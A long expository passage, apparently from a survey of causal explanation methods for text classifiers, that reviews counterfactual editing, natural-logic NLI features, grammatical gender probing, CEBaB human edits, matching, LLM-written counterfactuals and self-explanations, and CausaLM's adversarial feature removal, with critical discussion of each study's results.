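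The features that SynCo and SemCo change also overlap. SynCo uses syntax to choose which word to replace, but it mainly changes the meaning. "Wine produced by wineries" and "wine bought from wineries" have almost the same grammatical structure, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly want counterfactuals that preserve syntax. In this example, "produced by" is also the path between the two entities, which SemCo is supposed to change.

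A further problem is that Zhang and colleagues treat a text as a real counterfactual if its label, Y, has changed, but they test this by checking whether the classifier's prediction has changed. In one of their examples, "wounds caused by" scourging and thorns becomes "wounds produced by" them, and the label goes from Cause-Effect to Product-Producer. Most readers would probably still see a cause and its effect. If they are right, the classifier made a mistake, and the procedure has turned that mistake into a training label. The procedure also discards texts where an edit changes the true relation but the classifier doesn't respond, which is just as damaging because such texts are the best evidence that a classifier relies on the wrong feature.

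In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) draw the distinction that is missing here, between counterfactuals that explain a model, which should change its prediction, and counterfactuals that serve as training data, which should change the true label. (Estimating an effect requires neither, since an edit that leaves the prediction unchanged is evidence of a small effect.) They asked 90 people to label edited texts from three tasks and compared the share of changed labels with the shares found by 15 judge models. Independent judges fine-tuned on the task's own dataset were more often the furthest from the human results than the closest. The classifier in SynCo and SemCo is also trained on the task's own data. Even the best judge was off by 22.78 percentage points on average. None of the three tasks was relation classification, so the size of the error on that task is unknown.

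A language model can write the edited texts instead, but it also gets relations wrong. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports a manual check of 100 relation-classification texts written by GPT-3.5, now an old model. One common error was reversing the entities. For example, GPT-3.5 changed a flight that departs from an airport into one that arrives there, but labelled the relation Destination-Entity even though the flight (the entity) comes before the airport (the destination). Another common error was stating the new relation between the wrong words. Training on GPT-3.5's texts lowered performance on the dataset TACRED by about four points, and combining SynCo and SemCo worked better for relation classification. Their rules about which words may change therefore seem useful in practice, even though they do not isolate a feature.

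### Monotonicity and word relations in natural language inference

In natural language inference, we sometimes know from logic exactly how two features of meaning determine the label. For example, the frame "I do not have any ___" can be filled with "sugar" for the premise and "brown sugar" for the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis, because somebody who has no sugar has no brown sugar. With the frame "I have some ___", the same two terms give no entailment, because the sugar might be white.

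The frames differ in monotonicity. A sentence with an upward frame stays true when a broader term replaces a narrower one, as when "I have some brown sugar" becomes "I have some sugar". A sentence with a downward frame stays true when a narrower term replaces a broader one. The label follows from the frame's monotonicity and the relation between the two terms.

| Premise term compared with hypothesis term | Upward frame | Downward frame |
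|---|---|---|
| Narrower (brown sugar, sugar) | entailment | no entailment |
| Broader (mammal, lion) | no entailment | entailment |
| Neither (computer, pomegranate) | no entailment | no entailment |

In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023) ask whether classifiers use these two features or rely on surface wording. The graph in the later version, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (2024), includes the monotonicity and surface form of the frame, and the relation and surface form of the word pair. Monotonicity and relation determine the true label. Arrows run from the true label and each of the four features to the prediction.

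The arrow from the label represents a classifier that combines monotonicity and relation correctly. It cannot be literal, since a classifier never receives the label. The other arrows represent shortcuts, such as predicting "no entailment" for every downward frame or whenever a certain word appears.

Rozanova and colleagues adapted a method that Stolfo and colleagues had used for arithmetic word problems. They searched an existing dataset for pairs of examples that differ in one of four ways, and found between 14,270 and 25,960 pairs of each kind.

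| What changes | Should the prediction change? | Example (premise term / hypothesis term) |
|---|---|---|
| Word pair and its relation | yes | "There's a cat on the pc / machine" becomes "There's a cat on the tree / fruit tree" |
| Word pair, same relation | no | "There are no students / first-year students yet" becomes "There are no people / women yet" |
| Frame and its monotonicity | yes | "You can't live without fruit / strawberries" becomes "All fruit / strawberries study English" |
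| Frame, same monotonicity | no | "He has no interest in seafood / oysters" becomes "I don't want to argue about this in front of seafood / oysters" |

The measure in each case is the share of pairs for which the predicted class changes. Rozanova and colleagues call this share a total effect when the true label changes and a direct effect of surface form when it does not. An ideal classifier would have a total effect of 1 and a direct effect of 0. Both quantities are looser than the effects defined for the news classifier, because they count changes regardless of direction and the total effect covers only swaps that alter the label. The total effect also includes any response to surface form, so the gap between the two is the useful number. This gap is approximate because the two sets of pairs come from separate samples.

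The models are fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and BART, which are small by current standards, and InfoBERT, which had the top score on a difficult inference benchmark in January 2023. SNLI and MNLI are large general training sets, while HELP is a small one built to teach this kind of logic. The results for changes of word pair were as follows.

| Model and training data | Total effect (ideal: 1) | Direct effect (ideal: 0) |
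|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 0.350 | 0.341 |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 0.361 | 0.332 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.613 | 0.343 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI and HELP | 0.754 | 0.276 |
| BART, MNLI | 0.618 | 0.342 |
| BART, MNLI and HELP | 0.766 | 0.268 |
| RoBERTa, four general datasets | 0.682 | 0.294 |
| InfoBERT | 0.674 | 0.291 |

BERT changed its prediction in about a third of cases whether or not it should have, so there is little sign that it used the relation between the words. RoBERTa and BART did use it, but a third of the irrelevant swaps also changed their predictions. Training on HELP improved the results for both relevant and irrelevant swaps. This surprised Rozanova and colleagues, because earlier probing had found slightly less information about word relations in RoBERTa after the same training. Here too, probe accuracy was a poor guide to what a model uses.

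A classifier that ignores the frame and predicts entailment whenever the premise term is narrower can get perfect scores on this table. If each relevant swap exchanges a narrower-to-broader pair for a broader-to-narrower one, the classifier's prediction always changes when it should, for a score of 1, and never changes when a swap keeps the relation, for a score of 0. Yet it is wrong about these pairs in every downward frame. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa trained on MNLI does something like this, but they did not test the suspicion by measuring the direct effect of the word relation.

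When the frame was changed, RoBERTa trained on MNLI was the least sensitive of all the models to changes of monotonicity, and its total effect was even slightly below its direct effect. It was also among the most robust to irrelevant changes of frame, but any classifier that hardly responds to the frame will be. After training on HELP, its sensitivity was among the highest, while its two-class accuracy on MNLI fell from 94.1% to 66.8%. InfoBERT had 94.3% accuracy on the same benchmark and low sensitivity to the frame. A benchmark score therefore seems to reveal little about whether a model uses monotonicity.

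The part of the graph that I would trust least is "surface form".

The two frames about seafood have the same monotonicity but differ in topic, length, grammar and plausibility. "Surface form" therefore includes nearly all of a sentence's meaning as well as its wording, and a large direct effect does not show whether the classifier responded to the meaning or the wording. Some combinations, such as strawberries that study English, are also unlike anything in ordinary training data.

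Sometimes the value of the feature is in doubt. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, compared an automatic monotonicity tagger with hand tags for 200 sentences and found 25 disagreements. About ten involved words such as "only" and "many", whose monotonicity linguists dispute. For a sentence with such a word, it may be unclear whether a swap has changed the feature.

### Grammatical gender and number

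In Spanish, changing one word can force changes in others. "El programador talentoso escribió el código" means "The talented programmer wrote the code". If the programmer is a woman, the noun, its article and its adjective all change, giving "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". Changing only the noun would make the sentence ungrammatical, and a model might then respond to the error instead of the gender.

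*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) includes grammatical agreement in its causal graph. In this graph, the meaning a writer wants to convey influences the choice of dictionary words and their grammatical features, which together determine the word forms. The language model computes its vectors from these forms. An arrow runs from a noun's gender to the form of every word that must agree with it, and a grammatical parse identifies those words. The intervention changes one noun's gender and re-inflects the words that depend on it, so the changes to the article and adjective are part of the intervention, not a side effect.

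The rest of the sentence stays the same, even if the result is odd. For example, one edit changes a woman who gave birth to six babies into a man. Amini and colleagues accept such results because they want to break the link between a noun's gender and the contexts in which it usually occurs. A native speaker judged 73 of 100 sampled edits to be correct, with 76% correct for gender and 70% for number. The incorrect edits could account for part of any measured difference.

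The method cannot change the gender of a noun like "puente" (bridge), which is always masculine. Causal inference requires overlap, meaning that every combination of values being compared must be possible, and a feminine "puente" is not. Amini and colleagues therefore restrict the gender experiments to animate nouns, but the gender of these nouns usually carries meaning too. "Programadora" (programmer) is grammatically feminine and also refers to a woman. Grammatical gender is separate from meaning in nouns like "víctima" (victim), which is feminine whether the victim is a man or a woman, but the gender of these nouns is also fixed, so nobody can intervene on it. The measured effect of grammatical gender therefore includes the effect of describing a different person. Number has the same problem, because a plural noun refers to more than one thing.

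The outcome in this study is a representation, the vector a language model computes for a word, rather than a class, so the average effect of gender is also a vector. Amini and colleagues calculate it by subtracting the vector for the feminine version of each sentence from the vector for the masculine version and averaging the differences. A classifier that uses these vectors may ignore the direction of the change, so gender can affect the representation without affecting the prediction.

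They compared this paired estimate with the observed difference between sentences with masculine and feminine nouns. For nouns in BERT, the cosine similarity between the two estimates, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.96 for number and 0.80 for gender. Confounding by context therefore seems to matter more for gender. The paired estimates agreed well between two collections of Spanish text, while the observed differences varied more. Estimates from artificial template sentences differed considerably from those for natural text, so even a paired estimate depends on which sentences are averaged.

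The edited sentences also show that a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. Probes recovered a noun's gender from a vector for the whole sentence with over 90% accuracy on ordinary text, but only about 60% on data that included the edited sentences. The probes had apparently relied on context, such as who usually gives birth, as much as on gender itself.

In an experiment that comes closer to measuring a classifier's output, Amini and colleagues hid an adjective describing a noun and compared the probabilities RoBERTa gave to 30 candidate adjectives before and after changing the noun's gender. "Hermoso" or "hermosa" (beautiful) became more likely with feminine nouns, and "racional" (rational) with masculine ones. They added the probabilities of each adjective's masculine and feminine forms, so agreement alone does not explain the result. Using the same edited sentences but measuring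 the probability of a class instead of the adjectives would give the causal concept effect of gender on a text classifier.

### Word-level style and sentence structure

Mu, Lei and Li (2025), in *Trace Is in Sentences*, try to separate features at the scale of a whole text. They train a classifier to detect text written by ChatGPT and want it to rely on how the sentences relate to one another (S) rather than on ChatGPT's typical word choice (Z). Paraphrasing easily disguises word choice but, they argue, hardly affects the relations between sentences. In their graph, arrows run from the text to Z and S, and from both to the prediction. This reverses the usual arrow from features to text because Z and S are computed from the finished text.

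To change Z, they randomly replace 30% of the verbs and nouns with synonyms. To keep S the same, they preserve the position embeddings, the vectors that encode each sentence's place in the text.

Replacing words keeps the sentences in order but does not hold the relations between them fixed. The classifier represents each sentence by the average of its word vectors and computes the relations between sentences from those averages, so new words change the relations too. The links a reader notices can also change. Suppose a text contains "The detector failed" and "Engineers replaced the detector". If "sensor" replaces "detector" in only one of these sentences, it is less clear that both are about the same device.

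The swap also leaves much of the style unchanged, including at least 70% of the verbs and nouns, all the adjectives, the punctuation and connectives such as "moreover". Randomly chosen synonyms can introduce a style that neither ChatGPT nor a human writer would use, and few synonyms have exactly the same meaning. So the edit does not isolate style, because it changes only part of the style and also changes some of the structure and probably some of the meaning.

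The resulting change in the prediction measures only the effect of this particular kind of rewording. Mu and colleagues describe it as a natural indirect effect, with the text held at its original value, but the text cannot stay the same while its words change. The penalty they add in training is also puzzling because, as written, it compares the change in the prediction with the prediction itself. A penalty for relying on word choice would push the change towards zero.

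The detector does withstand rewording. On English texts with synonym replacements it was 99.43% accurate, compared with 95.74% for a standard RoBERTa classifier. But the standard classifier reached 99.03% after further training on such texts, without treating sentence structure specially. The gap was wider for texts translated into another language and back (98.57% compared with 94.40%). That might reflect reliance on structure. But Mu and colleagues also fine-tuned their detector on a different collection, which they organised into groups of texts with similar meanings, so the training data may explain part of the gap. Shuffling the sentences of each text would have tested reliance on structure more directly, because it changes their order and keeps every word.

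## Edited, generated and matched texts as counterfactuals

The experiments on syntax and wording mostly changed texts by rule, for example by re-inflecting a noun or replacing words with synonyms. No such rule can turn a restaurant review about bad food into one about good food, because diners describe food in too many different ways. Somebody has to write the changed review or find a suitable existing one.

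Suppose we want to know how much the rude service in the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" affects a classifier's prediction. A person can change the ending to "and friendly waiter", and so can a language model if we tell it what to change. We can also search a collection for a review that praises the food, the decor and the service, such as "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service". Each of these texts stands in for the review that the same diner would have written after the same dinner with a friendlier waiter, which nobody can observe.

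A human editor understands the request but costs money and has to guess what the diner would have written. A language model costs less but may make changes that nobody requested. A matched review was written by a real diner, but about a different meal at a different place. Matching is back-door adjustment carried out one text at a time, because it holds the recorded features fixed and lets everything else vary. Gat and colleagues point out that leftover differences, such as length and writing style, do not bias the average effect as long as they are unrelated to the feature. These differences do matter for a single review, because its counterfactual should keep its own author's style.

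### Human edits in CEBaB

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews with human edits, so that researchers could check explanation methods against measured effects. They started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Workers changed one aspect of a review (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unknown and tried to leave the rest alone. "Unknown" means the review does not reveal what the diner thought of that aspect. With the edits, the collection has 15,089 texts. Five workers judged the aspects in each text, and five gave it an overall rating of one to five stars.

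Abraham and colleagues illustrate the edits with the lobster review, which they made up. Real reviews are longer.

| Change | Text | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 4 |
| Food to negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2 |
| Food to unknown | Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 3 |
| Service to positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 |
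| Ambiance to negative | Excellent lobster, but lousy decor and rude waiter. | 3 |

Subtracting a classifier's outputs on two versions that differ in only one aspect gives an estimate of that aspect's effect for this review.

In 99% of the aspect edits, at least three of the five judges agreed that the aspect had the intended value. The judges also labelled the other three aspects, so their labels show whether an edit accidentally changed one of those, but not whether it changed anything else. For example, one original reads "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant." To make the noise negative, a worker turned it into "an extremely loud restaurant". The most common rating fell from three stars to one, but the edit had also removed the mention of the hotel. Another pair consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the same sentence with "loved" instead of "hated". It counts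 as a change of ambiance from negative to unknown, but it also reverses the diner's whole verdict, and the rating rises from one star to five.

Even good edits vary, as shown by the collection's 176 pairs of edits made to the same review with the same goal. Most pairs differ by at most one star. That is reasonable agreement, but one star is more than the average effect of some aspects.

### Do people and BERT respond to the aspects in the same way?

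The change in the workers' star ratings is the effect on the true label, and the change in a classifier's output is the effect on its prediction. Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict the stars, training it on only one version of each review so that it could not learn the effects by comparing versions. The average effects, in stars, were as follows.

| Aspect | Negative to positive: people | BERT | Negative to unknown: people | BERT | Positive to unknown: people | BERT |
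|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

Abraham and colleagues call the two sets of effects "well-aligned" and conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. For changes from negative to positive, both sets rank food first, followed by service, ambiance and noise. The sizes agree for food and noise, but BERT's effect is 45% larger than the human one for service and 37% larger for ambiance. The effect of food is almost twice that of service for human readers, but only about a third larger for BERT. Somebody who used the human effects to predict BERT's behaviour would know which aspect has the largest effect, but would badly underestimate how much service changes the predicted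 rating.

Part of the gap may arise because the averages cover different reviews. If they all covered the same reviews, changing service from negative to positive would have the same effect as changing it from negative to unknown and then from unknown to positive. For BERT, the two routes nearly agree, at 1.42 and 0.89 + 0.45 = 1.34 stars. For people, they differ, at 0.98 and 0.91 + 0.53 = 1.44 stars. The human averages for different changes must therefore cover different reviews, which could make the 0.98 figure too low. "Well-aligned" fairly describes the ranking, but these averages are weak evidence that BERT gives service the same weight as readers do, and they are also compatible with large disagreements about individual reviews.

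### Scoring explanation methods against the edits

The main use of the edited pairs was to grade explanation methods. A method predicts how the classifier's class probabilities will change when one aspect of a review changes. Its error is the distance between the predicted and the actual change, averaged over the pairs. Abraham and colleagues use three distances:

- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of changes.
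- Cosine distance compares only their directions. It is 0 for the same direction, 1 for unrelated directions and 2 for opposite ones.
- Normdiff compares only their overall sizes.

For example, suppose a classifier has three classes and the actual change is −0.6 for "negative", 0 for "neutral" and +0.6 for "positive". A method that predicts −0.3, 0 and +0.3 has a cosine distance of 0, because the direction is right, and an L2 distance and normdiff of 0.42, because the predicted change is too small. A method that predicts +0.6, 0 and −0.6 has a cosine distance of 2 and an L2 distance of 1.70, because the direction is reversed, but its normdiff is 0 because the size of the change is right.

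Abraham and colleagues included matching as a simple baseline. It predicts a review's aspect labels, changes one of them, picks a random original review with the resulting combination of labels, and takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. One competing method, the S-Learner, fits a simple regression from the aspect labels to the classifier's output and then changes one label. ConceptSHAP calculates Shapley values for features instead of words. The errors for the five-star BERT classifier were as follows.

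| Method | L2 | Cosine | Normdiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Observed difference | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random prediction | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The matching baseline was best or tied for best on most measures. It had the lowest normdiff and tied for the best cosine distance (0.59) with INLP, a method that erases a feature from the model's internal representation, but the S-Learner did better on L2. When the task had only two classes, matching had by far the lowest L2 error (0.19, compared with 0.31 for the S-Learner) but a worse cosine distance.

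A method that predicts hardly any change can also get a misleadingly good L2 score, because its error is then about the size of the true effect. This seems to be the case for TCAV, whose L2 error is almost the same as that of matching, although the directions it predicted were no better than random.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Matching and the S-Learner had the direction of the change and predicted labels for the other aspects. TCAV and ConceptSHAP had neither, but they did have access to the network's weights. On this evidence, knowing what else a review expresses is more useful than having access to the classifier's weights.

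### Writing the causal graph into a prompt

Gat and colleagues used the same human edits to test whether language models could write the counterfactuals. The causal graph determines the prompt, which names the feature to change, its new value and the confounders to hold fixed. Mediators can change unless the aim is to measure a direct effect.

In CEBaB's graph, the four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise) share a cause but do not affect one another, so a prompt to change the service should keep the other three fixed. It must let the star rating change, because otherwise the language model would have to offset better service by making something else worse.

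Gat and colleagues generated rewrites in three ways. They gave ChatGPT the instructions alone, gave it the instructions with three human edits as examples, and fine-tuned T5, a much smaller model, on CEBaB's human edits.

However, ChatGPT took about 245 seconds to rewrite 100 reviews, while a matching method took about 0.3 seconds. Gat and colleagues therefore also used ChatGPT's rewrites to train a better matching method, which does not need a language model to generate text after training.

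### Training a matching space

The learned matching method uses an encoder, a network that turns each text into a vector. Gat and colleagues train it so that the vector for a review is most similar to the vectors of its best stand-ins. For the lobster review and a change to friendly service, the training data contain four kinds of text, from the most to the least suitable:

1. ChatGPT's rewrites that change only the service.
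2. Other diners' reviews with the same values for food, ambiance and noise.
3. Rewrites that change the wrong aspect, such as "Excellent lobster and rude waiter", which leaves out the decor.
4. Other diners' reviews with different values for food, ambiance or noise.

Small classifiers predict the aspects of each text. They sort the existing reviews into suitable and unsuitable matches and filter out rewrites in which ChatGPT changed another aspect by mistake.

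Training then compares every pair of kinds, which makes six comparisons. If s₊ is the cosine similarity between the review and the more suitable text, and s₋ its similarity to the less suitable one, the penalty for one comparison is

−log [ exp(s₊/0.1) / (exp(s₊/0.1) + exp(s₋/0.1)) ]

If the more suitable text has a similarity of 0.8 and the less suitable one has 0.6, the penalty is 0.13. If the two similarities are swapped, the penalty rises to 2.13. Minimising the total penalty moves the encoder towards giving more suitable texts higher similarities.

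The method explains a new prediction by selecting, among existing reviews that have the new value of the feature, the one most similar to the original. The encoder is trained without the classifier's predictions, so the same encoder can be used with any classifier.

### How close the stand-ins came to the human edits

Gat and colleagues compared the methods on five classifiers: three small fine-tuned models and two versions of Llama 2, a general language model from Meta. The errors below are averages over the classifiers, the three distances and 24 changes (six per aspect).

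| Stand-in | One text | Average of ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5 fine-tuned on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching baseline from CEBaB | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewrites came much closer to the human edits than matched reviews did, but the comparison favours rewrites in two ways. The fine-tuned T5 model learned from the same collection of edits that supplied the correct answers, so it may have picked up the human editors' habits, including bad ones. Human editors and language models also keep most of the original wording, while a matched review has different words throughout. If the diner would have written quite a different review after a better dinner, the benchmark would not count that in favour of matching. Later tests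 on texts generated from a known causal model ranked matching above generation.

Much of the error in matching comes from chance, as the results for ten texts show. The average of ten random reviews with the new value had an error of 0.54, which is lower than the error of one match from the baseline and almost as low as that of one match from the learned method. Reviews differ in the dishes they mention, their complaints and their wording, and the effects of these differences partly cancel out over ten reviews. With the learned method, however, the L2 error in explaining one of the small classifiers began to rise after about 20 matches, because the additional reviews were increasingly poor matches.

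When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool of candidates, the error of learned matching fell to 0.09. The encoder can therefore pick out a good counterfactual if the pool contains one, but a pool of about 730 ordinary reviews usually doesn't. Using ChatGPT's rewrites to guide the encoder's training made little difference with that ordinary pool. The average L2 error was 0.65 for the full method and 0.66 without the rewrites.

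Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets about topics such as abortion and climate change, using a classifier that predicts the writer's stance and treating the writer's age, gender and job as the features. Rewriting again did best, but this time GPT-4 had written the "correct" counterfactuals, and the rewrites being tested came from ChatGPT, a model from the same company. These features are also harder to identify in a text than food or service. To make a teenager's tweet sound as if a farmer had written it, GPT-4 added "Gosh" and "ma" and put the writer "out in the fields". The classifier's response to this tweet shows the effect of GPT-4's portrayal of a farmer, which may differ from the effect of a real farmer's writing.

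### Order-faithfulness and the theorem

Gat and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for counterfactual texts, based on a criterion they call order-faithfulness. An explanation method is order-faithful if its expected scores rank any two changes, such as service from bad to good and food from bad to good, in the same order as their true causal concept effects.

This is a modest demand. A method that doubled every effect would meet it, because the order would stay the same. Gat and colleagues argue that any explanation that accurately describes a model's reasoning must at least meet it. However, the definition compares signed effects, so a change that lowers the prediction by 0.5 ranks below one that raises it by 0.1, although most people would call the larger change more important.

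Their theorem holds that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful for every process that generates texts and every pair of changes. The proof rests on the following premises:

1. The classifier's output is a single number, and the texts are independent draws from the process in question.
2. Each text has a true counterfactual. The classifier's average output on these counterfactuals is its average output under the intervention.
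3. The output on the stand-in equals the output on the true counterfactual plus an error, ε.
4. The error averages to zero.

The average output on the stand-ins therefore equals the average output under the intervention. The difference between the averages for the feature's two values is the causal concept effect. If a method's expected scores equal the true effects, they are also in the same order.

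The third premise is harmless, since any two numbers differ by some amount. The fourth is that the rewrites produce the right prediction on average, which is what someone who doubts the rewrites would want proved. It is also stronger than necessary, because the theorem only requires the estimates to be correctly ordered, not correct on average. Gat and colleagues include this premise in their definition of an approximate counterfactual, so rewrites with a systematic error do not meet the definition and cannot be a counterexample to the theorem. The theorem therefore does not establish whether any actual language model's rewrites are order-faithful.

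Suppose good service truly raises a classifier's probability of "positive" by 0.30 and good food raises it by 0.35. If a language model also makes the rest of the review more positive whenever it makes the waiter friendly, and this adds another 0.10, service will appear to have an effect of 0.40 and will rank above food. Generating more rewrites won't remove this systematic error, because they will all tend to have the same fault.

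The error also depends on the classifier. Gat and colleagues mention a hypothetical classifier that has learned to associate long texts with negative sentiment. If a language model's rewrites are usually shorter than the originals, estimates based on them will be biased for this classifier but could be fine for one that ignores length.

The premise can be relaxed a little. If the average error for every change is at most b in either direction, the ranking is still correct for any two changes whose true effects differ by more than 2b. For BERT, the effects of changing food and service from negative to positive are 0.48 stars apart, so average errors of less than 0.24 stars in each would not change their order. Service and ambiance are only 0.15 stars apart, so errors of 0.08 stars in opposite directions could reverse their order.

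The benchmark results do not show whether the errors average to zero, because they measure distances, which are never negative and so cannot cancel. If the errors of ten rewrites of the same review were independent and centred on zero, averaging the rewrites should reduce the error to roughly a third, but for ChatGPT with examples it fell only from 0.30 to 0.28. Most of the error must therefore be shared by all ten rewrites or come from the single human edit used as the correct answer. Errors shared by the rewrites of one review might still cancel out across reviews. Comparing the average signed effect of each aspect in the rewrites with its average in the human edits would test this more directly, although it would still treat the human edits as the truth.

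According to the other half of the theorem, a hidden common cause can make methods that use only observed data give wrong results. The proof uses a classifier that adds a fixed amount when the hidden cause has a certain value and subtracts the same amount when the feature has the corresponding value. In ordinary data, the two values always occur together, so the amounts cancel out. Intervening on the feature changes it without changing the hidden cause, so the feature's effect appears.

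For simplicity, Gat and colleagues let this classifier read the hidden cause directly. A real classifier could respond to it only through some trace in the text. A language model that rewrites the text would then have to preserve this trace without being told that it matters. Otherwise, its error would no longer average to zero. Hidden common causes can therefore bias rewrites too. The theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that the rewrites are right on average.

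### Asking a language model about its own classifications

When the classifier is a general language model, we can ask it to write its own counterfactuals. The model classifies a text, rewrites it with the aim of changing its own answer, and then classifies the rewrite. Unlike the instructions for CEBaB, the request specifies the desired answer and lets the model choose which features to change. The last step tests whether the model correctly predicted what would change its answer.

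Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For sentences from film reviews, the model's rewrite received the intended label 84% to 99% of the time for six of the models, but only 42% of the time for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Larger models did not always do better. On natural language inference, the rates ranged from 23% for the larger of two Gemma 2 models to 91% for the smaller one.

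These rates are for a fresh conversation, in which the model receives only the rewritten text. The results could be very different when the earlier conversation was kept, even though the rewritten texts were the same. Llama 3.3's rate rose from 67% to 99% when the task was to judge from a description whether a person earned more than $50,000. For a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the rate on film reviews fell from 92% to 54%. The fresh conversation is the right test for explaining a classifier that receives only the text, because the earlier conversation contains the target label.

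High success rates can also come from large edits. The successful rewrites of film-review sentences differed from the originals by 42% to 80% in edit distance, depending on the model. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports a general trade-off between changing the prediction and keeping edits small. By default, the models wrote counterfactuals that changed the prediction in a trivial way. They did not try to predict their own response to a rewrite, and explicitly instructing them to do so did not significantly improve the results.

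Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, studied ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The share of rewrites that changed the model's own prediction ranged from 3% to 97%, depending on the model, the task and the prompt. The results for film reviews with the basic prompt were as follows.

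| Llama 3 model | Predictions changed | Qwen 2.5 model | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 3% | 1.5 billion parameters | 17% |
| 3 billion | 44% | 7 billion | 65% |
| 8 billion | 80% | 32 billion | 92% |
| 70 billion | 82% | 72 billion | 94% |

Across all the settings, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This cannot continue for long, since the largest models are already above 80%, but today's leading models are much more capable than any of these and probably succeed more often.

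Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the words responsible for a prediction before rewriting the text. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this made the edits overlap more with the passages human annotators marked as important. But the edits did not change the prediction more reliably. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of edited film reviews that changed the prediction fell from 92% to 82%. Edits can therefore match human explanations more closely but show less accurately which words the model relies on.

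Even a rate of 100% would not show which features the model relies on. In a sample exchange from the same study, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The prediction changes from negative to positive, as it should. But the rewrite changes every judgment in the sentence, so it would probably change the prediction of almost any sentiment classifier, including one that responds only to "dull".

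In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested smaller changes. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 to name the words that had decided a classification, masked those words, and had the same model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment. For short product reviews, replacing one word changed GPT-4o's classification in 69% of cases, and replacing three words changed it in 93%. For long film reviews, replacing three words changed it in only 44% of cases. Showing GPT-4o a counterfactual before it chose the words raised this to 46%, or two more reviews in a sample of 100. Tan and colleagues did not test replacing randomly chosen words for comparison. Since the model picks the new words to reverse the sentiment, some classifications might have changed whichever words it had named.

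## Removing a feature from the model's internal representation

Rewriting an article about a politician so that it is about someone else can easily change other features of the text, whether a person or a machine does the rewriting. The alternative, which requires no counterfactual text, is to leave the article unchanged and remove the information about the politician from the vectors that represent it inside the classifier. If those vectors contained no information about him, the prediction could not depend on him, and the change in the prediction would show how much he had mattered.

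### Training a model to forget

Feder and colleagues developed this idea in *CausaLM*. Their structural model has two equations, with a noise term ε in each:

- (C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(ε₁): the features, each either present or absent
- X = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε₂): the text

To find the effect of C₀, one would ideally replace g with a process that writes text from the other features as if C₀ had never existed. Nobody can run such a process, so Feder and colleagues instead intervene on the encoder, the part of the model that turns text into vectors. They want a second encoder that gives the same vector to two texts that differ only in C₀ but represents the other features as before. The second condition rules out an encoder that gives every text the same vector.

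In practice, the method protects only the features that someone names. Feder and colleagues call the feature whose effect they want the treated concept, and the possible confounders that the encoder should keep the control concepts. The method has five steps:

1. Keep one copy of the pretrained language model BERT unchanged.
2. Train another copy further on its usual tasks, which are guessing hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. Attach two small classifiers to its vectors, one to predict the control feature and one to predict the treated feature.
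3. Let the classifier for the treated feature predict as well as it can, while the encoder learns to make it fail. This is adversarial training.
4. Train a classifier for the actual task, such as sentiment, on each of the two encoders.
5. Run both classifiers on the same test texts and compare their class probabilities.

During steps 2 and 3, the encoder minimises

L(hidden words) + L(next sentence) + L(control) − λ L(treated)

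where each L is the error on one task and λ sets the weight of the forgetting. The minus sign rewards the encoder for vectors from which the treated feature is hard to predict.

In step 5, the method adds up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' class probabilities for each text, then averages these sums over the texts. If one classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the sum for that text is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

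To remove the adjective feature, Feder and colleagues hid all the adjectives in a text and an equal number of other words. The adversarial task was to guess whether a hidden word was an adjective, and the control task was to label the parts of speech of the other words. Gender and race served as each other's control features.

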